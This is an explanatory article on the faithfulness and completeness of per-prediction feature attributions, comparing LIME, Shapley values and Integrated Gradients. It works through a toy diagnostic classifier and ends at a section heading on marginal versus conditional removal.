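# Faithfulness and completeness of per-prediction feature attributions for classifiers

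## Per-prediction attributions, and the meanings of faithfulness and completeness

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into spam and not spam, or patients into diagnoses. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from examples, and the most accurate ones perform too many calculations on each input for a person to follow. Researchers in explainable AI look for ways to describe what such models do. One of the most common is the feature attribution, a list of numbers, one per input feature, that assigns credit for a single prediction. If a model turns down a loan application, an attribution might show that the applicant's debts counted heavily against approval and that a steady income counted a little in favour.

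Such lists can matter legally. US creditors who deny a consumer credit must state their principal reasons, and developers have proposed explanation algorithms for writing these statements. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the rules and the purposes behind them both require the stated reasons to match the real basis of the model's decision. An attribution is unfaithful if it misstates what the model did, and incomplete if it omits something the reader needed, even when what it includes is accurate. Researchers use both words in more than one sense.

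### What a classifier outputs

For each input, a typical classifier computes a raw score for every class, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to one: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If the logits are z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class c is

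p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and it becomes the prediction. Because of the division, every probability depends on all the logits. Adding the same amount to each logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

A made-up classifier with three symptoms and three diagnoses is small enough to check by hand. Its features are fever, cough and sneezing, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its logits are:

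- flu = 2 × fever + 2 × cough
- cold = 1.5 × cough + 2 × sneezing
- allergy = −1 × fever + 2 × sneezing

A patient with all three symptoms gets logits of 4 for flu, 3.5 for cold and 1 for allergy. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 33.1 and 2.7, which total 90.4. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 60.4%, 36.6% and 3.0%, so the model predicts flu. A competing class is any class other than the predicted one to which the model gives appreciable probability. Cold is a competing class here, while allergy hardly qualifies.

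### Attributions, baselines and scope

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector holding each feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. The paper justifies using a baseline by pointing out that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For object recognition, it suggests an all-black image. In the medical example, the natural baseline is a patient with none of the three symptoms. That patient's logits are all zero, so the classifier gives each diagnosis a probability of one third.

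| Class | Baseline logit | Patient's logit | Baseline probability | Patient's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0 | 4 | 33.3% | 60.4% |
| Cold | 0 | 3.5 | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| Allergy | 0 | 1 | 33.3% | 3.0% |

In the allergy row, the logit rises by 1 between the baseline and the patient, but the probability falls by about 30 percentage points because the other two logits rise much more. Either number can serve as the class score, the quantity an attribution explains, so readers need to know which one an allergy attribution divides among the features in order to interpret it.

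The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common options: a vector of zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the kind of input, such as a blurred image. Its example is a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so the second gets all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each attribution is correct for its baseline.

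An attribution of this kind is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes a model's behaviour in general. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat this distinction as one of scope. The three formulas above describe globally how the example model scores patients. They show that cough matters a good deal for flu, but the cough term is zero for a patient who does not cough. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, points out more generally that features important to a model overall may be unimportant near a particular input, and vice versa.

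### Faithfulness and plausibility

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set the stronger requirement that an explanation represent the reasoning process behind the prediction. Anyone with access to a model can observe its behaviour by changing the input and reading the output, but cannot observe its decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. The behavioural definition is more workable for attributions, although it too allows competing formulas that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

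In Shanklin and colleagues' formal version of the behavioural definition for classifiers, the evaluator tests the score of the predicted class and keeps that class fixed while varying the input. A high faithfulness mark therefore applies only to that class's score. An attribution could account perfectly for the patient's flu score and contain nothing about the cold.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect any such simplification to diverge from the model on some inputs. They see little use in proving one method after another unfaithful by counterexample, and would rather know for which models, tasks and regions of input a method is faithful enough to use. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that complete faithfulness is often impossible unless the explanation is the whole model. The diagnostic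 example is an exception only because its whole model fits on three lines, so we can check an explanation against it.

Plausibility is a separate property, defined as how convincing people find an explanation. The opening figure of Ribeiro and colleagues shows a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, with sneezing and headache marked as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Most readers would accept sneezing as a sign of flu, but in the example classifier, sneezing does not enter the flu logit. An attribution for that logit that gave sneezing credit would therefore be plausible but wrong about the model.

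Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model may be the worst outcome. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

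In recent experiments, the two properties also diverged during training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of training models with guidance about what their explanations should look like. In its controlled setting, a shortcut (an incidental cue that happens to predict the label) competes with the real evidence. Objectives that acted on the attributions gave the largest gains in plausibility, but a different objective gave most of the gains in robustness and in reliance on the real evidence. An attribution that looked more sensible did not mean that the model had stopped using the shortcut.

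An explanation can meet a strict standard of faithfulness and still mislead. Some text classifiers have two parts, one that selects words and one that predicts from the selected words alone. Researchers have generally accepted the selection as a faithful explanation, because the predictor provably had no other input. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to guess the decisions of such systems using only the positions of the selected words. They guessed right on 69% of film reviews for one system, where chance was 50%, and on 42% of news items for another, where chance was 25%. The design allows the predictors to use this pattern of positions, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the result does not prove they did. A reader would assume that the decision was based on the meaning of the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg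 conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete" without some account of what readers take an explanation to mean.

### Three things called completeness

The narrowest sense is arithmetical. For Sundararajan and colleagues, an attribution is complete when its numbers add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n = F(x) − F(x′)

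Here F is the class score, x the input and x′ the baseline. Other authors call this property efficiency or local accuracy; the name sum completeness distinguishes it from other properties called completeness. The attributions must add up to 4 for the patient's flu logit and to about 27 percentage points for the flu probability. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the property as a sanity check that is most clearly desirable when the size of the score matters, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. They consider it less clearly desirable when the model only has to pick the top label, which is all that many classifiers do.

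Attributions can have the correct sum and still be wrong. For example, a list that gave all 4 units of the flu logit to sneezing would have the correct sum, although sneezing has no effect on that logit. Reputable methods can also divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Their method, integrated gradients, follows the output along a straight line from baseline to input and gives the first number all the credit. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which the features could change, gives each number half. Both lists sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

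Human-computer interaction research uses a broader sense of completeness. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows a pair of terms from formal logic, where a system is sound if it can derive only true statements and complete if it can derive all of them. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). Soundness in this sense is close to faithfulness. Designers can vary the two properties separately, as the paper's experiment with a music recommender did. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of each kind of loss. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree reduces soundness,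 because the explanation describes a different model. Explaining a model with 10,000 features as if it used only the ten most informative ones reduces completeness.

Neither sense singles out the classes that the classifier did not predict, but these are central to the definition of completeness in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022). An earlier idea of completeness was to explain all of a network's parameters, whereas the paper aims to explain all of the network's class probabilities. A complete explanation in this sense must be able to answer three kinds of question about every class the network has learned: why this class, what if it were not this class, and why this class rather than that one. For a photograph of a spoonbill, an answer to "why spoonbill?" highlights the pink, round body, which flamingos share. An answer to "why spoonbill, rather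 than flamingo?" highlights the missing S-shaped neck.

Taken literally, the definition is very demanding, because it includes questions such as "why bluejay?" about a photograph of a dog and a cat, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar call irrelevant. A more usable form of class completeness requires an explanation to account for the competing classes, which for the patient means the cold. How probable a class must be to count as a competitor is partly a matter of judgement. The definition also does not guarantee faithfulness. AlRegib and Prabhushankar support the definition by splitting the class probabilities, which sum to one, into terms that correspond to their three kinds of question. This supports their choice of questions but does not show whether a given method answers them accurately.

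The terms used in other papers do not match these three senses. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, uses "correctness" for faithfulness and "coherence" for plausibility. It divides completeness into how much of the model's inner workings an explanation describes and how well the explanation agrees with the model's outputs, and it treats "why not?" questions separately, as contrastivity. According to Shanklin and colleagues, some authors use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. A claim that a method is complete therefore needs to include a definition of "complete".

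The patient example shows that an explanation can be complete in one sense but not in another. A list of three numbers that add up exactly to the flu logit has sum completeness, but it omits the cold and most of the model. A note that names the most heavily weighted symptom for each diagnosis covers every class, but it has no numbers to add up and leaves out most of the weights. The three formulas and the softmax function describe the whole model correctly, but they assign no credit for this patient, and a reader has to do the arithmetic to find that the cold came within half a logit of the flu. The remark that fever raised the flu score is sound but not complete in any of the three senses.

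*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) observes that many explanation pipelines cover only the predicted class and discard the evidence for its competitors. LIME can explain any class, but Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately, so a doctor who asks only about flu receives an attribution only for flu. In the patient's case, this omits the evidence for another diagnosis that the model gives a probability of more than one in three.

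## How LIME assigns credit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats the classifier as a black box, and only needs to submit inputs and read the resulting scores. It relies on the idea that a simple model can approximate a complicated one in a small region, even if no simple model could do so everywhere. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, fits a linear model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's scores on them, and reports the coefficients as the attribution.

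### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input using interpretable features, which are words for a text and superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) for an image. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0). The classifier may use a quite different representation internally, so LIME also needs a rule for turning an on/off list back into an input. Switching off a word removes it from the text, and switching off a superpixel greys it out.

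LIME then draws a number of random on/off lists, each keeping some of the original features and dropping the rest. It rebuilds the input for each list and records the classifier's probability for one chosen class. Each sample gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted samples, with nonzero coefficients for only a limited number of features.

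In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered input and z′ is its on/off list (the prime does not denote a baseline in these formulas). The classifier's score for the chosen class is f(z), and the surrogate's prediction is g(z′) = w · z′, where w holds one coefficient per interpretable feature. In practice the surrogate also has an intercept, its prediction when every feature is off. The sum L runs over all the samples and measures how poorly the surrogate matches the classifier. The weight π_x(z) depends on a distance measure D and a kernel width σ, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The term Ω is zero if at most K coefficients differ from zero and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to at most K features.

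Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit their weights by least squares. With 5,000 samples, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction by Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

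Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways LIME can fail. First, a list of present and absent patches can't express a property of the whole image's colour, such as the sepia tone that might lead a model to label a photograph as retro. Second, the classifier may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate is faithful. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the samples and showing the result to the user.

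### The flu prediction worked through

Three symptoms have only eight on/off combinations, so LIME doesn't need to sample them randomly for this patient. The table shows the classifier's flu probability for each combination, and the prediction of a linear surrogate fitted with all combinations weighted equally and no penalty.

| Fever | Cough | Sneezing | Flu probability | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
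| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.386 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.802 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.574 | 0.533 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.918 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.445 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.604 | 0.592 |

The coefficients are 0.416 for fever, 0.147 for cough and −0.356 for sneezing, with an intercept of 0.386. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive a formula for such coefficients for a very wide kernel and many samples. Each feature's coefficient is twice the difference between the average score with that feature on and the overall average score. For fever, these averages are 0.697 and 0.489, which gives 0.416. This is also the average effect of adding fever across the four combinations of the other symptoms: 0.510 with neither, 0.344 with only a cough, 0.359 with only sneezing and 0.449 with both.

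Sneezing gets a large negative coefficient even though it does not enter the flu logit. It raises the logits for cold and allergy, and the softmax then lowers the flu probability. If LIME were explaining the flu logit instead, the surrogate would match it exactly, with coefficients of 2, 2 and 0.

The three coefficients add up to 0.206, but the flu probability rose by 0.270 between the baseline and the patient. LIME therefore lacks sum completeness. The coefficients add up to the surrogate's own rise, from 0.386 to 0.592, and the least-squares fit does not force the surrogate to match the classifier at the baseline or the patient. The surrogate reproduces about 98.6% of the variation in the eight probabilities, which is a good fit by the usual standard, yet the sum is off by nearly a quarter. The same kind of regression with certain other weights yields Shapley values, which do add up to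 the rise in the classifier's probability.

### The kernel width

Equal weights correspond to a very wide kernel. As the kernel narrows, the surrogate depends more on the patient's own symptoms and on the cases with one symptom removed. Without a penalty, the coefficients approach the effects of those single removals: 0.449 for fever, 0.181 for cough and −0.315 for sneezing. Their sum, 0.316, is too large, whereas with equal weights it was too small. The ranking stays the same in this small example, but it could change in larger ones.

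In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset. Changing the kernel width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and a width of 0.1 gave every feature a coefficient of zero. At that width, nearly all the weight fell on the original input, so the regression had almost nothing to compare it with. LIME's software also uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. The penalty hardly matters when thousands of samples carry substantial weight, but it dominates the fit when nearly all the weights are close to zero. Narrowing the kernel in LIME can therefore produce an empty explanation, even though it should make the explanation more local and the classifier easier to imitate.

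LIME's explanations can mislead even when the model being explained is linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables of numbers. They proved that its coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes, but that the constant of proportionality varies between features. Features that the model ignores get coefficients near zero. For a model equal to 10 times one feature minus 10 times another, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

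Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the standard software more closely. They find that a coefficient can change sign as the kernel width varies, so that a feature counts for the prediction at one width and against it at another. They recommend large widths, where the coefficients stabilize, and consider the default satisfactory. For linear models of text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that the explanations change little once the width passes a certain point. But a wide kernel gives up much of the locality that was LIME's reason for fitting a surrogate around one input.

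Gaudel and colleagues propose S-LIME, a variant that draws samples at about the desired distance and weights them equally, whereas LIME switches features fully on or off and then weights the results. In an image, for example, S-LIME dims a superpixel slightly instead of blanking it out. As the distance shrinks, its coefficients approach the classifier's gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods by R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces, using the best width for each. On the Compas dataset, S-LIME averaged 0.79 for a small neural network and LIME averaged 0.31. For a logistic regression on the same data, the averages were 1.00 and 0.42.

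S-LIME's improvement largely disappears for decision trees and random forests. Their scores change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local explanation again assigns no credit to any feature. S-LIME also cannot handle text, because a word is either present or absent, with nothing in between. For one deep network, the best width differed between inputs by a factor of about 200, which makes a single default hard to justify.

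### Random samples

An image with 60 superpixels has more than 10¹⁸ on/off combinations, and the software samples 1,000 of them by default. Two runs on the same image therefore use different samples and can give different coefficients. *ABLE* (2025) treats stability as a basic requirement, meaning that an explanation should not change significantly with a new random seed or slight input noise. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists variation between runs among LIME's limitations, along with the difficulty of choosing a kernel width when there are many features.

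More samples make LIME's explanations more stable. In their first paper, Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a linear model, the random error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that image explanations also converge, but the number of samples they prove sufficient grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and exponentially as the kernel narrows. At the software's default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone exceeds 10²⁷. Fewer samples may be enough, since their own runs with 1,000 samples came close to the predicted values on simple models. Users can check stability by running LIME several times and comparing the results, although a stable answer may still depend heavily on the other settings.

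### Segments, bins and the number of features

The way LIME divides an image into segments, called superpixels, also affects how it assigns credit. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape falls inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape crosses p superpixels, each gets about (1/2)^(p−1), assuming a wide kernel. Two superpixels get 1/2 each, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape. Four get 1/8 each, for a total of only 1/2, although the detector's output still rises from 0 to 1. Part of an image can therefore look less important only because the segmentation algorithm cut through it.

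The replacement colour also affects the coefficient. By default, the software replaces a superpixel with its own average colour. If the superpixel is nearly uniform, the altered image looks almost the same as the original, so the coefficient can be close to zero even when the classifier relies on that superpixel.

For tables of numbers, LIME divides each feature into bins, by default four with equal shares of the data. A feature is "on" when its value falls in the same bin as the original. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg show how this binning can affect the explanation of a linear model with ten features and evenly spread data. They kept the model and an input near the middle of the range fixed, and changed the number of bins from four to five. This brought all of LIME's coefficients close to zero, because the average value in the central bin matched the average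 across the others.

Binning is a second reason for the lack of sum completeness. Two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the classifier gives them different scores, and a single surrogate cannot match both scores. Conversely, two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations.

Limiting the number of features removes further information. If the patient's explanation can have only two features, fever and sneezing keep the same coefficients and cough drops out. The surrogate's prediction for the patient then falls from 0.592 to 0.519, compared with a true probability of 0.604. With unevenly weighted samples, the remaining coefficients can also shift, because they absorb part of the missing feature's effect. A shorter list is easier to read, but the classifier may still have used features that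 are not on it.

### Error near the input

The surrogate's average error can hide larger errors close to the input, where accuracy matters most. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 inputs near its decision boundary. He fitted a logistic surrogate around each input, without LIME's proximity weights, and tested it on new samples. The mean squared difference in probability was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood (a typical error of about 23 percentage points) but 0.1094 close to the input (about 33 points). Only about 4% of the samples were that close, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

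Burger also used LIME's own fitting procedure to explain a random forest trained on census data. Across 250 inputs, changing how the samples were drawn altered the coefficients without a comparable change in the surrogates' error on new samples. Surrogates that imitate the classifier about equally well can therefore assign credit differently, and their error is no basis for choosing between them. This supports Sarpong and Commey's advice to report the assumptions behind an attribution alongside its numbers. For LIME, those assumptions include the distribution of the samples.

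Some samples may also be impossible. In a separate test on the census data, Burger added independent random noise to five numerical features and found that 72.86% of the results broke physical constraints, for example by containing a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not lower the rate, which was 73.20%. LIME's default bins keep each feature within its observed range, but they don't preserve correlations, so samples can still combine values that never occur together.

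Recent variants reduce the error by changing the sampling, the surrogate or both. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which samples more tightly around the input and fits a nonlinear surrogate. At the default kernel width, it had lower and less variable error than LIME on the Diabetes and Wine datasets for all three kinds of classifier tested. However, a nonlinear surrogate is harder to interpret because it no longer has one coefficient that describes a feature's effect throughout the neighbourhood.

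### Which classes LIME explains

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph to which the Inception network gave probabilities of 32% for electric guitar, 24% for acoustic guitar and 21% for Labrador. For each class, they show a picture highlighting the superpixels that support it. The fretboard in the electric guitar picture helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Extra classes add little computation, because the classifier returns all its probabilities for each altered image, so LIME can reuse the samples and only has to run another regression.

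What a user sees depends on the settings. The current documentation for the LIME software gives these defaults:

| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum features in the fit | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Classes explained | Class 1 | Class 1 | Five most probable |

Classes are numbered from 0, so the default, class 1, is the second in the list. This default is sensible for two classes, because the attribution for one is the attribution for the other with the signs reversed. With three or more classes, the default attribution may not explain the predicted class. In the diagnostic example, the second class is cold, whether the classes are listed as flu, cold, allergy or in alphabetical order. Under the same equal-weight fit as before, a user who kept the default would get coefficients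 of −0.216 for fever, 0.036 for cough and 0.269 for sneezing. These describe the probability of a cold, although the model predicted flu.

Users can instead request the most probable class or the top several. The standard web display also includes a bar chart of the top classes' probabilities, so a reader may learn that the cold had a probability of 36.6% without seeing which symptoms supported it. For images, the software computes explanations for five classes, but its display function draws one class at a time. By default, it shows at most five superpixels and leaves out those that count against the class.

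## How Shapley-value attributions assign credit

LIME's coefficients for the flu prediction add up to 0.206, although the flu probability rose by 0.270. Shapley-value attributions always add up to the whole rise. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide what a team earns among its members. For a classifier, the features are the team members and the class score is the earnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this idea SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and gave their software the same name.

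### The formula

The formula requires a score for every subset of the features. Let v(S) be the class score when only the features in subset S are present. In the simplest version, each absent feature takes its baseline value, so the full set has the patient's own score and the empty set has the baseline score. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is the change in score when i is added to S.

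This change usually depends on which features are already present. Shapley's answer was to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average each feature's contributions:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, n is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it equals 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 for each S that contains just one of them.

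### The flu probability worked through

The eight flu probabilities in the LIME example are the values of v(S) for this patient, with the symptom-free patient as the baseline. Three symptoms have six possible orders:

| Order | Fever | Cough | Sneezing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough, sneezing | 0.510 | 0.075 | −0.315 | 0.270 |
| Fever, sneezing, cough | 0.510 | 0.181 | −0.421 | 0.270 |
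| Cough, fever, sneezing | 0.344 | 0.241 | −0.315 | 0.270 |
| Cough, sneezing, fever | 0.449 | 0.241 | −0.420 | 0.270 |
| Sneezing, fever, cough | 0.359 | 0.181 | −0.270 | 0.270 |
| Sneezing, cough, fever | 0.449 | 0.091 | −0.270 | 0.270 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.437 | 0.168 | −0.335 | 0.270 |

Cough adds 0.241 to the flu probability when it is added first but only 0.075 when it is added right after fever, because fever alone has already raised the probability to 84.4% and little further increase is possible.

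The last column shows why sum completeness holds. In any order, the features move the score step by step from its baseline value to its value for the patient, and each step's change is credited to one feature. The changes in each row therefore add up to the difference between the two scores, and so do the features' average changes across the rows.

Each Shapley value here is 0.021 higher than the LIME coefficient for the same symptom. This difference is a third of the amount by which LIME's sum fell short. Adding an equal share of the shortfall to each coefficient always produces the Shapley values when there are three features and LIME's fit uses equal weights, but the two lists can differ less regularly when there are more features.

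### Probability or logit

The same calculation on the flu logit gives a very different list:

| Class score | Fever | Cough | Sneezing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu probability | 0.437 | 0.168 | −0.335 | 0.270 |
| Flu logit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The patient, baseline, predicted class and method are the same, but switching from the logit to the probability changes sneezing from strong counter-evidence to no effect. Fever and cough get equal credit on the logit, but their credit is in a ratio of 2.6 to 1 on the probability.

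Each list is correct for the score it explains. As in the LIME example, sneezing lowers the flu probability only by raising the other two logits. Cough gets less credit than fever on the probability scale partly because it also raises the cold logit.

Researchers do not agree on which score to explain. For models with several classes, Sarpong and Commey define the attribution on the logit, whereas Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, define it on the probability. Lundberg and Lee used both scales in one experiment comparing methods on images of handwritten digits. They used DeepLIFT to explain a normalized version of the scores before the softmax, and SHAP and LIME to explain the network's output after it.

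The word "logit" can also mean the log-odds of a probability, ln[p / (1 − p)], so anyone who reads that a method "explains the logit" needs to find out which meaning is intended. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) note that the log-odds alone are enough for a two-class model, whose probabilities sum to one, and they develop a version of the Shapley value for several classes at once. For the log-odds of flu against the other two diagnoses together, the patient's attributions are about 2.25 for fever, 0.86 for cough and −2.00 for sneezing.

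### The axioms

The case for Shapley values rests largely on a uniqueness theorem. Only one way of dividing the total satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to v of all features minus v of none. This is sum completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get the same credit.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
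- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two games, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.

Symmetry makes the averaging necessary. Always adding fever first, then cough, then sneezing, as in the first row of the table of orders, would satisfy the other three conditions, but the credit would depend on an arbitrary ranking of the symptoms.

Lundberg and Lee use a different set of conditions. Besides efficiency, they require that missing features get no credit (missingness) and that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution to every subset rises or stays the same (consistency). They claim that these three conditions determine the Shapley value without symmetry. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that symmetry is needed, because adding features in one fixed order also meets all three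 conditions but can give different credit. For a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1 in the input being explained and nearly always 0 in the data, a fixed order gives practically all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

Additivity is harder to justify than the other axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient", since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Additivity does suit some classifiers. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its Shapley values are the averages of the trees' Shapley values.

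### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also has sum completeness. It moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and accumulates each feature's gradient on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At each point, the gradients divide the small change in the score among the features, and these changes add up to the total.

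The patient's symptoms are either present or absent, but the example's formulas also accept values in between, such as half a fever. For the flu probability, Integrated Gradients then gives about 0.547 for fever, 0.211 for cough and −0.488 for sneezing. These also sum to 0.270, but sneezing counts almost 50% more against flu than it did with the Shapley value.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how the Shapley value relates to Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in a single jump. If each feature instead moves in many tiny jumps, randomly ordered across all features, most orders stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the input. As the jumps shrink, the Shapley values of these small steps approach Integrated Gradients. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients scores the model on dimmed versions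 of the picture, whereas the Shapley value uses versions with some pixels blacked out. Integrated Gradients also needs a usable gradient, which tree ensembles lack.

The original paper's claims that its axioms uniquely determine Integrated Gradients have counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Uniqueness alone can't determine which method to use, because each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of conditions.

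### Three ways to remove a feature

A classifier normally needs a value for every feature, so an explainer must substitute a value for any absent feature. A fixed baseline is the simplest choice, but its meaning can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that predicts from height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zeros. A man's gender gets a credit of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the person and the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

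Many explainers therefore average over the data. Marginal removal fills in the absent features from randomly chosen people, regardless of the features already known. Conditional removal draws only on people who share the known features:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S holds the patient's known features, X is a random person from the data, and X_rest holds that person's values for the absent features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

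The flu logit shows how far they can diverge. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients both cough and sneeze, the other half do neither, and half of each group has a fever. The average flu logit at the clinic is then 2. For the patient with all three symptoms, the three removal rules give these attributions:

| Removal | Fever | Cough | Sneezing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (no symptoms) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
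| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

At this clinic, cough and sneezing always occur together, but the flu formula uses only cough. Marginal removal therefore gives cough all the credit. Under conditional removal, knowing whether a patient sneezes also reveals whether the patient coughs, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

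### The dispute over marginal and conditional removal

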